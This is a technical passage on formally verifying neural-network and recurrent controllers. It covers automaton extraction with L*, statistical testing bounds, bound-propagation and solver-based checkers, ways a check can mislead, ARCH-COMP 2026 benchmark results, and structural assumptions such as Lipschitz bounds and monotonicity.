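Some controllers are recurrent neural networks, which carry a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next, so their actions can depend on the whole history of observations. If the observations come from a finite list, a possible structure hypothesis is that the network behaves like a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that updates its state on each input and either accepts or rejects the sequence so far.

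Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns such an automaton from membership and equivalence queries. For example, a network might receive the reading c (clear) or o (obstacle) at each step and brake whenever the last two readings were both o. L* collects sequences of readings, called words, and a list of endings to append to them. It treats two words as leading to the same state if the network gives the same answer for both whenever the same ending from the list is appended to each.

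At first the list contains only the empty ending. The network does not brake after the empty word, after c or after o, so L* proposes an automaton with one state that never brakes. The equivalence query returns the counterexample oo, and L* adds the ending o to its list. This separates the empty word from the word o, because the network brakes after oo but not after o. The word oo needs a third state, so the new automaton has states for zero, one, and at least two obstacle readings in a row. The second equivalence query confirms this automaton. L* tested eleven words in total.

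Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) state in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* that if some finite automaton describes the target and all answers are correct, L* returns the smallest such automaton. It takes a number of steps polynomial in the automaton's size and the length of the longest counterexample. Both conditions can fail for a recurrent network. Its behaviour may be too complex for any finite automaton to describe, in which case L* may never stop, and the equivalence queries may get wrong answers.

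### Why the equivalence query is the weak point

Answering a membership query takes one run of the network, but an equivalence query is harder because it covers infinitely many words and the network's hidden state can take a practically unlimited number of values. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) consider it probably intractable to answer equivalence queries exactly, so they approximate the answer.

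Their method divides the space of hidden states into cells, starting with a single cell, and treats each cell as one state of a second automaton. It then explores this automaton and the one from L* side by side. When the two disagree about a word, it checks the word against the network. If the L* automaton was wrong, the word becomes a counterexample. If the division was too coarse, the method splits a cell. The first split is deliberately fine, because otherwise the method may accept a tiny, wrong automaton.

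The method worked well on small languages. It recovered each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark whose automata have at most five states, in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random automata of various sizes and gave each extraction 30 seconds. In 36 cases, the extracted automaton was identical to the one the network was trained on. For the networks trained on automata with ten states and three letters, the extracted automata agreed with the network on at least 99.8 per cent of random words, even at a length of 1,000. On the same networks, an older method that splits every dimension of the hidden state in two did not finish within 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

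They also compared their equivalence query with random sampling on two networks that had learned to recognise balanced parentheses. The automata extracted with their method agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training words and handled parentheses nested eight deep, while those extracted with random sampling agreed on 87 and 94 per cent and handled depths of only two and three. No finite automaton handles every depth, so the structure hypothesis is false for a network that has learned the language perfectly.

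The counterexamples also revealed errors in the networks. One network classified simple email addresses with 100 per cent accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test words. The method took 1.6 seconds to find that the network wrongly accepted "25.net", while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. However, the method could not extract a good automaton from this network. The last automaton it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training words.

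Even so, a "yes" to an equivalence query is not reliable, because the L* automaton and the divided hidden-state space are both guesses about the network and can agree while both are wrong. Weiss and colleagues say this, and it happened in one of the 54 experiments, where the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. Proving a property of an extracted automaton therefore does not establish that the network has the same property.

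### Verifying controllers with memory

Khmelnitsky and colleagues check the safety property during learning. Whenever L* proposes an automaton, a model checker (a program that analyses finite systems exhaustively) looks for a word that the automaton accepts but the specification forbids. If the network also accepts the word, the method has found a real fault; otherwise, the word becomes a new counterexample for L*. In their experiments, this found faults faster than random testing or extracting an automaton first and checking it afterwards. Loops in the automaton also often made it possible to generalise one fault to a family of failing words.

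If the proposed automaton satisfies the specification, the method then uses random words to check that the network accepts only words the automaton accepts. The result holds only for the distribution from which those words are drawn. By default, all letters are equally likely, and each word ends with a fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 0.1, words have nine letters on average, and fewer than one in a thousand reaches 66. A network that wrongly accepted every word of 66 letters or more would still meet an error limit of 0.001. For a controller that takes ten readings a second, everything after the first six and a half seconds would be left unchecked.

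Other researchers avoid the equivalence query by using the extracted controller instead of the network. They work with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), models with random transitions in which the controller sees only part of the state. In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network, restricted it to a finite memory and verified the resulting finite model. They still needed knowledge of the application to choose the memory structure.

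Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, derive the memory from the network itself. They insert a small layer of B neurons that rounds the network's hidden state to B values, each −1, 0 or 1, which gives at most 3^B memory states. They read the transitions between these states off simulated runs. A model checker then tests the finite controller in the model. If the controller fails, the method either allows more memory or retrains the network on data generated from the counterexamples, depending on how random the controller's actions are in the critical states.

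*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), extends this approach to larger models. The method extracts a finite controller from the network, which it treats as a black box, and a model checker computes exactly how well that controller performs. A second version looks for a controller that works for a whole set of models. It finds the model in which the current controller does worst, adds it to the training set and repeats, much as CEGIS does with counterexamples. The guarantee covers only the finite controller, so it holds even though the method does not show that this controller is equivalent to the network.

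With this approach, the finite controller may perform worse than the network. It may also need too many states. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises work by Carr and co-authors because the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension of the hidden state, which restricts their method to small networks. This is a fair objection to dividing the hidden state in advance, since even two values for each of 50 dimensions give 2⁵⁰ cells. It applies less to L*, which adds states only when the network's outputs require them, or to the black-box extraction of Hudák and colleagues.

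### What failure-free test runs can establish

When no sound checker is available, statistics can take its place. Suppose a controller fails in more than a fraction e of all runs. One run then succeeds with a probability below 1 − e, and m independent runs all succeed with a probability below (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). This is no greater than d if

m ≥ ln(1/d)/e

After that many runs without a failure, the failure rate is at most e with confidence 1 − d. For e = d = 0.001, this takes 6,908 runs. The confidence is a property of the test, meaning that a controller with a higher failure rate would pass with a probability of at most 0.001. Raising the confidence by reducing d to one in a million only doubles the number of runs, but reducing the failure rate bound e to one in a million instead requires 6.9 million.

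The calculation assumes one test of one fixed controller. CEGIS and L* may test dozens of candidates, and each test is another chance for a bad one to pass. Each candidate needs fresh runs, because the learner has already adapted to the old ones. One remedy is to allow an error probability of d/2 for the first test, d/4 for the second and so on, so that the total stays below d. The tenth test then needs 13,840 runs.

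The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If no starting state is more than ten times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing. Without such a limit, the test result doesn't bound the failure rate in use.

The gap can be extreme if the tests sample single states instead of whole runs. For example, the loop x' = 0.6x becomes unsafe if its controller is changed to output u = 3 whenever |x| is below 0.00005, because one step from there leads to about 3. These states make up only 0.005 per cent of the interval from −1 to 1, so 6,908 randomly chosen states would miss them all about seven times in ten. The conclusion that at most 0.1 per cent of states fail would be true, but every run would fail, because the loop shrinks x at every step and reaches these states within 20 steps.

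An adversary can choose any starting state, whatever the distribution. In the four-dimensional box, 6,908 random states would have about a one per cent chance of hitting the unsafe island, but an adversary needs to choose only one of the island's 194,481 states. The safety property covers this case because it applies to every initial state.

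## Checking a candidate with solvers and guaranteed bounds

A sound checker must account for every state in a region, including the few that random tests would almost certainly miss. It tries either to prove a condition for the whole region or to find a state that violates it. For an invariant, the conditions on initial and unsafe states are usually easier to check than the closure condition, because they involve only the candidate set, while the closure condition also involves the network and the plant.

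Many checkers accept only boxes as regions, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable, but a barrier certificate B defines its set by the inequality B(x) ≤ 0. For several kinds of certificate, Li and colleagues surround the set with a box and check an either-or condition at every state in the box. For closure, the condition is that either B(x) > 0, so x is outside the set, or B(g(x)) ≤ 0, so its successor is inside. They warn that a simpler check, which requires the certificate to decrease everywhere in the box, is likely to fail even for valid certificates.

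### Bound propagation on the two-neuron loop

The plant is again x' = 1.1x + u with the controller u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), and the candidate invariant is |x| ≤ 1. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the next state between −1.6 and 1.6, so the proof fails, although the true range is −0.6 to 0.6.

One remedy is to split the region into four cells of width 0.5. If x lies between 0.5 and 1, then 1.1x lies between 0.55 and 1.1, the first neuron's output lies between 0.5 and 1, and the second neuron's output is 0. So u lies between −0.5 and −0.25, and the next state lies between 0.05 and 0.85. The cell from 0 to 0.5 gives −0.25 to 0.55, and the two negative cells mirror these results. All four ranges lie between −1 and 1, which proves closure. Two cells are not enough, because the cell from 0 to 1 gives an upper limit of 1.1. For a cell of width w that ends at 1, the limit is 0.6 + 0.5w,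 so the error shrinks in proportion to the width.

Another remedy is to track how each quantity depends on x. When x is between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0. Substituting these expressions instead of their ranges gives x' = 1.1x − 0.5x = 0.6x, which lies between 0 and 0.6. The same calculation for x between −1 and 0 gives −0.6 to 0, so two cells now give the exact range.

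Linear bounds can even prove closure without any split. When a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) stays below the line 0.5z + 0.5 and above the line sz, for any slope s from 0 to 1. The first neuron lowers the next state and the second raises it. An upper bound on x' therefore uses the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second:

x' ≤ 1.1x − 0.5sx + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.5) = (0.85 − 0.5s)x + 0.25

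The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1.1 − 0.5s. With s = 0 the bound is 1.1 and the proof fails. With s = 1 the bound is 0.6, which is exact, and by symmetry the lower bound is −0.6. Every slope in the range gives a sound bound, so a program can search for the best one.

### Relaxation and splitting in alpha-beta-CROWN

The "alpha" in the verifier name alpha-beta-CROWN refers to these adjustable slopes. The verifier works backwards from the output of the expression, replacing each operation with a linear bound until only the state variables remain. It chooses the upper or lower bound according to the sign of the coefficient. The resulting linear function is easy to minimize over a box because each variable takes its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if it is negative. Li and colleagues report that one backward pass takes about as long as computing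 a gradient.

The same procedure works for any operation with known linear bounds. For example, if x and y are between 0 and 1, their product xy is at least 0 and at least x + y − 1, and at most x and at most y. Tangents and chords bound a sine. The verifier can therefore treat the controller, the plant and the certificate as one expression. In continuous time, the conditions involve the certificate's gradient, so the verifier adds the gradient calculation to the expression and bounds that too.

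A typical run has three stages. A gradient-based search first looks for a counterexample, which would rule out a proof. If it finds none, the program computes bounds for the whole box. If these are inconclusive, the program begins branch-and-bound, which splits the box, discards every cell where the bounds prove the condition, and splits the rest again. One common rule is to split the variable with the largest product of coefficient size and range, because it loosens the bound most. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of cells at once, and the search for counterexamples continues inside them. If time runs out, the program returns "unknown".

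The number of cells can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. For example, cutting each of twelve variables into four pieces gives about 17 million cells. The "beta" part of the method can instead split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. In the two-neuron loop this is the same as splitting the state at zero, but in a larger network it can determine a neuron's behaviour without cutting up every state variable.

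### Exact solvers and polynomial methods

An SMT solver searches for a violation by analyzing the formula. For a ReLU network and a linear plant, it can treat each neuron as active or inactive and rule out contradictory combinations. In the small loop, the two neurons cannot both have positive inputs. This leaves x' = 0.6x on either side of zero, so neither case leads outside |x| ≤ 1.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input z between −1 and 1 and output y, the constraints are

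y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ a and y ≤ z + 1 − a

With a = 1 they force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. An optimiser can maximise x' under these constraints and obtain 0.6. The method is exact apart from numerical error, but the network and plant must be piecewise linear or be replaced by an approximation with a proven error bound. In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with every neuron whose sign is not fixed.

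Sum-of-squares methods use polynomials instead. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can never be negative. For example, the certificate B(x) = x² − 1 falls by 0.64x², the square of 0.8x, at every step of the small loop. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, can search for such a decomposition and in some cases for the coefficients of B as well. However, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the plant, the control inputs and the candidate generally have to be polynomial, and that someone has to choose the terms that B may contain. The problem also grows quickly with the degree of the polynomials. For twelve variables, the matrix in the semidefinite program has 91 rows for degree four and 1,820 for degree eight. A failed search does not rule out a valid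 certificate, because some polynomials are never negative but still do not equal a sum of squares.

SMT solvers such as dReal handle smooth functions such as tanh and sine by combining logical reasoning with interval calculations. Vertovec and colleagues compared dReal with their own checker, which uses bound propagation and splitting, on identical tanh networks. The networks represented control barrier functions, which require only that every state in the set allow some action that keeps the system inside, without referring to a fixed controller.

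On two problems whose networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds, while bound propagation took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on a consumer graphics card. dReal ran out of time on a third problem with a network of this size and on a fourth with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. Bound propagation took 25 and 145 seconds on these two.

Network size was a poor predictor of how much computation a check needed. The larger network required about 9,000 regions, but another network with two layers of 64 neurons, for which the paper gives no dReal result, required three million regions and 36 minutes. The checker needed the smallest regions where the condition came close to failing. A certificate that satisfies its conditions with a wide margin therefore takes less computation to check than one that barely satisfies them.

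### Why the one-step check is hard, and why it is still lighter

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 paper by Katz and co-authors for the result that neural network verification is NP-complete. A violation can be slow to find but is quick to confirm. For a given pattern of active neurons, the network is a linear function, so linear programming can quickly determine whether any input fits the pattern and violates the condition.

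Finding a violation is hard because a ReLU network can encode satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all m clauses of a formula, where a clause is a condition such as "p or q or not r". The network gets one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 meaning true. For each clause, it adds x for every plain variable and 1 − x for every negated one, then turns the sum s into 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which is 1 if s is at least 1 and smaller otherwise. For each input, it also computes a penalty, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output is the total for the clauses minus the penalties. It never exceeds m, and some input reaches m exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A fast method for deciding whether the output stays below m would therefore also solve satisfiability.

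This problem is less severe for controllers with few state variables. A hidden layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ patterns of active and inactive neurons, but with two state variables at most 2,081 can occur. Each neuron switches along a straight line, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 pieces. With twelve state variables, the limit is about four trillion.

The one-step check is still easier than the closed-loop problem. It is decidable when the candidate has flat faces, the network uses ReLUs and the plant is linear, and it does not require following the loop for many steps. Following a network with 128 hidden neurons for fifty steps is equivalent to analyzing a network with 6,400, and the approximation error from each step carries into the next. A one-step check always starts from the exact candidate set, so its errors do not build up.

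This advantage depends on having a good candidate. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, argue that invariant-based proofs have been extremely difficult to use beyond the simplest dynamics. They instead train controllers that a verifier can prove safe for a fixed number of steps, and give the example of a drone that needs 50 steps to get past a series of obstacles.

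### How a check can mislead

A simulator's approximation errors can hide a violation, as in the gearbox example, or create a false one. CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses random simulation to look for violations. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it recomputes any violating run with guaranteed bounds before reporting a violation.

Rounding can make a checker accept a false claim. The soundness theorems for bound propagation assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, and the single-precision arithmetic common on GPUs keeps only about seven significant digits. Consider the loop x' = 1.00000001x. In single precision the factor rounds to 1, so a check that ignores rounding error concludes that x never leaves the set |x| ≤ 1. In fact, a run from x = 1 passes 2 after about 69 million steps, or 80 days at ten steps a second. Interval arithmetic prevents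 this error by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. A checker can also require a margin, such as |x'| ≤ 0.999, provided that the margin exceeds a proven bound on the rounding error.

Some solvers are exact only up to a tolerance, and the effect depends on which answers the tolerance applies to. If dReal finds no violation, the condition is proved. If it reports one, this may be a false alarm, because the state may violate only a slightly stricter condition.

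A tolerance in the condition itself has the opposite effect. An introductory example by Li and colleagues checks whether a Lyapunov function V satisfies V(g(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001. A run that satisfies this at every step brings V down to about 0.00001, so the check shows that the system gets close to the target but not that it converges to it. Without the factor 0.9, the same tolerance would be much more dangerous, because V could rise by almost 0.000001 at every step. At ten steps a second, it could rise by 1 in about 28 hours.

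The tolerance is needed because V is 0 at the target and stays 0 after a step, so it cannot strictly decrease there. Close to the target, the margin becomes so small that a verifier may keep splitting cells forever. A common alternative is to leave a small region around the target out of the check. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues prove that this is safe if V falls everywhere between an outer and an inner level and no run can leave through the sides of the box. Every run then enters the inner region and stays there, because to leave it would have to cross a boundary where V is falling.

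In discrete time, a run can jump across that boundary. The faulty controller from the discussion of test runs, which outputs u = 3 when |x| is below 0.00005, would pass a check that leaves out |x| < 0.0001, even though all its runs become unsafe. A discrete-time proof must therefore also show that every state left out of the check has a successor inside the invariant.

Checks at sampling instants can also miss what happens between them. A pendulum that swings back and forth once a second looks motionless if it is sampled once a second. The discrete model can also be wrong at the sampling instants themselves. The Euler method, which the ARCH competition uses for its discrete-time models, assumes that the rate of change at the start of a step holds throughout the step. If x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to x, twenty Euler steps of 0.05 seconds give 2.65, but the true value after one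 second is 2.72. One could therefore prove that x stays below 2.7 during that second in the model, even though it exceeds 2.7 in the plant.

### The 2026 competition

Set-based reachability tools follow the loop forward from the initial set, so they do not need a candidate. They accept nonlinear plants and usually cover the times between control updates, but their guarantee normally holds only up to a time limit. The computation they need grows with the number of steps and the number of pieces into which they must divide the initial set.

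The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems holds a yearly competition for such tools. In 2026, four tools attempted twelve benchmarks on the same server. The organisers do not rank the tools. All the networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The benchmarks covered 0.4 to 40 seconds of simulated motion, so no result proves safety for unlimited time.

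The tools differ mainly in how they represent sets. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries and record how the variables depend on each other. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds described above with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error interval. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and, for the network, zonotopes, which are simpler sets with flat faces. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes.

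The table gives Sasaki and colleagues' reported results for eleven of the benchmarks, with computing times in seconds. "Disproved" means the tool found a run that violates the specification, and a dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark and time limit | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, 5 s | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.12 | proved, 0.49 |
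| Cart with rotating weight, stay in a box, 20 s | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | – | proved, 65.6 |
| Same cart, reach a target, tanh controller, 5 s | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.9 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.12 |
| Same cart, reach a target, sigmoid controller, 5 s | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.15 |
| Unicycle, 10 s | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Single pendulum, 1 s | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.65 | disproved, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
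| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller, 1 s | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67.3 | – | proved, 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller, 0.4 s | disproved, 5.6 | disproved, 1.2 | – | disproved, 0.39 |
| Airplane, 2 s | disproved, 6.8 | disproved, 6.1 | – | disproved, 1.9 |
| Attitude control, 3 s | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | unclear, 0.92 | proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | proved, 33.4 | proved, 3,465.8 | – | smaller initial set only, 9.5 |
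| Navigation, standard controller, 6 s | proved, 411.6 | proved, 134.9 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller, 6 s | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22.5 | proved, 32.6 | proved, 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | unknown, 95.0 | – | – | smaller initial set only, 7.5 |
| Cart-pole, 10 s | smaller initial set only, 227.2 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

At least one tool settled every benchmark in the table except docking and the cart-pole. (CROWN-Reach's entry for the cart-pole appears in the report under the name "Balancing", which seems to be the same benchmark.)

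The proofs for smaller initial sets cover much less than they may seem to, because the reductions in each variable multiply. For the cart-pole, CORA reduced the range of each of the four variables to 40 per cent, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the original volume. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach reduced the range of each of six variables to 1 per cent, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

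Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its nonlinear specification, which lets the spacecraft move faster the further it is from its target. The problem may also be difficult because the initial safety margin is so narrow. At the corner of the initial set where the spacecraft is closest and fastest, its speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed there by two per cent already overlaps the unsafe set. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of initial velocities, which leaves a much larger margin. The cart-pole problem is difficult for a different reason. Its controller updates every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds of motion involve 500 passes through the network, each of which can add to the approximation error.

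Verification time can depend heavily on how a tool represents sets. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds. The time can also depend on how the controller was trained. In the navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states instead of single states.

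Two of the disagreements in the table come from a modeling difference and a reporting inconsistency, not from the strength of the tools. The other tools hold the controller's action constant between updates, while immrax assumes that the network changes it continuously. This changes the result for the single pendulum, because under continuous feedback a run from a corner of the initial set does not reach the required range in time. Both answers can be correct because they concern different closed loops. For attitude control, the report's results table lists the property as disproved by immrax, but the accompanying text describes it as verified by immrax.

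The remaining benchmark is an aircraft collision avoidance system in which networks advise the pilot to climb or descend. The specification requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose in response, but the tools considered only fixed strategies. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach analysed a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration. They proved the system safe for two of the four initial climb rates and unsafe for the other two. CORA and CROWN-Reach also analysed a pilot who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, and only one climb rate remained safe. At an initial rate of −22.5, the system is safe under the middle strategy but unsafe under the other, so checking only the middle strategy at that rate would miss a violation of the actual specification. Each of these checks took less than half a second.

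The set of solved cases has hardly changed since 2025, when the competition used the same benchmarks and hardware. The main progress was in speed. A rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model code cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

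## Which assumptions hold for neural network policies

Most of the learners and checkers described so far rely on some property of the network or the loop, such as ReLU neurons, a bounded slope or a box-shaped safe set. Some of these properties are true by construction, because the network's architecture guarantees them for any weights. Others are provable, meaning that training does not ensure them but a solver or a bound computation can sometimes establish them for a particular network. The rest are only observed, meaning that no test has contradicted them yet. The finite memory that an extracted automaton needs usually belongs to this last group, as does the assumption that a small decision tree can replace the network.

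As with the invariant search and the gearbox, a false assumption can at worst prevent a proof if a sound checker tests the result without using the assumption, but it can lead to a false certificate if the checker relies on it too.

### Piecewise linearity

A network whose hidden neurons are all ReLUs is piecewise linear by construction, so a checker can compute its exact outputs for an input region with flat faces. These outputs form a collection of flat-faced regions, and Tran and Xiang note that in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

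Depth is what makes this growth possible when there are few state variables. Take a layer of two neurons that computes

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which makes two pieces. Feeding the output into a second copy of the layer gives two peaks and four pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces. If all 20 neurons were in a single hidden layer, a function of one variable could have at most 21 pieces.

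Reading the architecture is enough to test this assumption, and many policies fail the test. For example, *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) studied simulated-robot policies whose neurons use the smooth functions tanh and SiLU. A checker can replace a smooth function with straight segments and stay sound, though no longer exact, if it adds a proven bound on the difference. Between −3 and 3, sixty equal segments follow tanh to within 0.001. If the checker leaves out the bound, its proof applies to the approximation rather than the original network.

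The closed loop is piecewise linear only if the plant is too. The torque from gravity on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle, so the pendulum's closed loop is not piecewise linear even with a ReLU controller.

### Lipschitz bounds and the grid argument

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its output changes by at most L times the change in its input. ReLU and tanh never have a slope above 1, and SiLU's slope stays below about 1.1. One can therefore compute a constant for a network of such neurons from its weights, by finding the most that each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs and multiplying the results. Layer normalisation is less convenient because it divides a layer's values by their spread, so its slope can be very large where the spread is small.

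A Lipschitz constant lets a checker prove a claim about infinitely many states with a finite number of evaluations. Suppose the checker has to show that some quantity, such as the distance from the next state to the edge of a candidate invariant, never falls below 0 in a region. The quantity has a Lipschitz constant of 10, and the checker evaluates the quantity at the centre of every cell in a grid with spacing 0.01. Every state is within 0.005 of the nearest centre in each variable, so the quantity differs between the two by at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. If the quantity is at least 0.05 at every centre, it is at least 0 everywhere in the region.

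If each variable ranges from 0 to 1, this takes 100 cells per variable, or 10,000 evaluations for two variables and a trillion for six. At a million evaluations a second, the proof would take eleven and a half days for six variables and 32 billion years for twelve. These figures assume that the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one variable. If the constant refers to straight-line distance, a corner of a six-dimensional cell is √6 times as far from the centre, and the grid needs 216 trillion points.

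The computed constants are also often loose. In the two-neuron controller u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), the first layer can stretch a difference by a factor of √2 and the second by √0.5, so the computed constant is their product, 1. The true constant is 0.5, because the two neurons are never active together. For the loop x' = 1.1x + u, adding the plant's slope gives 1.1 + 1 = 2.1, but the loop simplifies to x' = 0.6x, so its true constant is 0.6. An overestimate of this size requires 3.5 times as many grid points per variable, or about 1,800 times as many for six variables. Bound propagation with splitting is less affected because it uses the slopes in each cell instead of one constant for the whole region.

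Alavi and colleagues ran a Lipschitz-based method as a baseline on Lotka–Volterra models, which describe interacting populations. With two variables, it needed a million samples and 86 seconds. With three, five and ten variables, it used 64 million samples and found no certificate within 12 hours, and with 50 it ran out of memory. They configured the baseline themselves, so its developers might get somewhat better results, but a uniform grid grows exponentially with the number of variables under any settings.

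Estimating a network's Lipschitz constant from samples is risky because the estimate may be too small, which would make the proof wrong. If the constant is larger than necessary, the proof only takes more computation. Tran and Xiang describe one sampling method, by Weng and co-authors, which uses extreme value theory to estimate how steep a network is near a given input.

A Lipschitz constant estimated from samples can be too low, as an earlier example shows. The network in that example matches the two-neuron controller at −1, 0 and 1 but leads from x = 0.5 to the unsafe state 2.05. It needs only three extra neurons, which add a narrow triangular bump to the output, 1.75 high and 0.1 wide, centred on x = 0.5. Outside the bump, the loop still has a slope of 0.6, so if all samples fall there, the estimated constant is 0.6. Three evaluations then seem to prove that the set |x| ≤ 1 is closed.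 At −1, 0 and 1, the next state has a size of at most 0.6, and no state in the set is more than 0.5 from one of these points, so the next state could never exceed 0.9 in size. The true constant is 35.6, which would require about 90 evaluations, and several of them would fall on the bump.

### Monotone policies and monotone loops

A policy is monotone if raising a state variable can only move the action in one direction. A closed loop is monotone if it preserves order, meaning that whenever every variable of one state is at least as large as in another, the same is true of their successors. These definitions differ from the one used for the gearbox, where "monotonic" meant that a variable only rises or only falls over time.

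If a loop is monotone, a checker needs to evaluate only the lowest and highest corners of a box, because the successors of all other states in the box lie between the successors of those two corners. In the small loop, the slope of the controller is −0.5 times the number of active neurons. A crude bound that allows anything from zero to two active neurons puts this slope between −1 and 0. The slope of the loop is therefore between 0.1 and 1.1, which proves that the loop is monotone. Two runs of the network show that the ends of the interval |x| ≤ 1 map to −0.6 and 0.6, so the interval is closed. Plain interval arithmetic could not prove this without splitting the interval.

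Alavi and colleagues apply this idea at a much larger scale. They consider monotone systems whose unsafe set is upper-closed, meaning that raising a variable of an unsafe state, such as the number of cars on an overcrowded road, never makes it safe. They prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate. In sciduction's terms, the hypothesis that the certificate is monotone is valid. Because the system and the certificate both preserve order, the checker needs to evaluate only the corners of each cell.

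For the Lotka–Volterra models, this method needed 9 samples with two variables and 107 with a hundred. It certified a power-grid model with 13,659 variables from 13,666 samples in 13 minutes. The number of samples grows linearly with the number of variables, provided that the number of cells does not grow with it. So few samples could never show whether the system is monotone, so Alavi and colleagues take that knowledge from the system's physics or structure.

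A trained policy in the loop removes this source of knowledge, because reinforcement learning rewards performance and does not enforce monotonicity. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reviews the remedies. Adding a penalty during training discourages violations but does not rule them out. Liu and co-authors train an ordinary network and then use mixed-integer programming to prove that it is monotone. Sivaraman and co-authors alternate between training the network and using an SMT solver to search for violations, much as in CEGIS.

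Other methods constrain the weights. If no weight is negative and every activation function is non-decreasing, the output can only rise with the input. With ReLUs, such a network can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it cannot represent a brake command that rises with speed and levels off at full braking. Alavi and colleagues solve this by taking the minimum of several such networks. Activation functions with an upper limit also work, but according to *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), a poor choice of initial weights can then make the gradients vanish, which stalls training.

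Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2025), in *A Novel Switch-Type Policy Network for Resource Allocation Problems*, measured how a constraint of this kind affects performance. In one of their tasks, a server must choose which of four queues to serve. A switch-type policy that serves a queue would still serve it if that queue were longer and nothing else changed. To guarantee this, they score each queue separately with the same monotone network and serve the queue with the highest score. Making that queue longer can only raise its score.

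When Wigmore and colleagues trained and tested on the same queueing system, the constrained policy performed as well as an ordinary network and needed fewer training samples. They then trained each type on five systems and tested it on 95 others. Each policy's score was its average cost divided by that of MaxWeight, a standard rule. The constrained policy scored 0.87 and the ordinary one 33.7. Without the 19 systems in which the ordinary policy failed badly, its score was 1.20, so its average cost was still higher than MaxWeight's. In a routing task, the constrained policy scored 0.63 on unseen systems and the ordinary one 1.03.

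The constraint worked well here because many good rules for queues are switch-type, and for some simplified problems there is a proof that the best one is. Wigmore and colleagues also had to choose the direction of the constraint for each input, which they did by training with different signs and comparing the results. The best inventory policies are often monotone as well, but *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) argues that the constraints either make the network less expressive or make it hard to train, and that they leave out other known properties of good policies.

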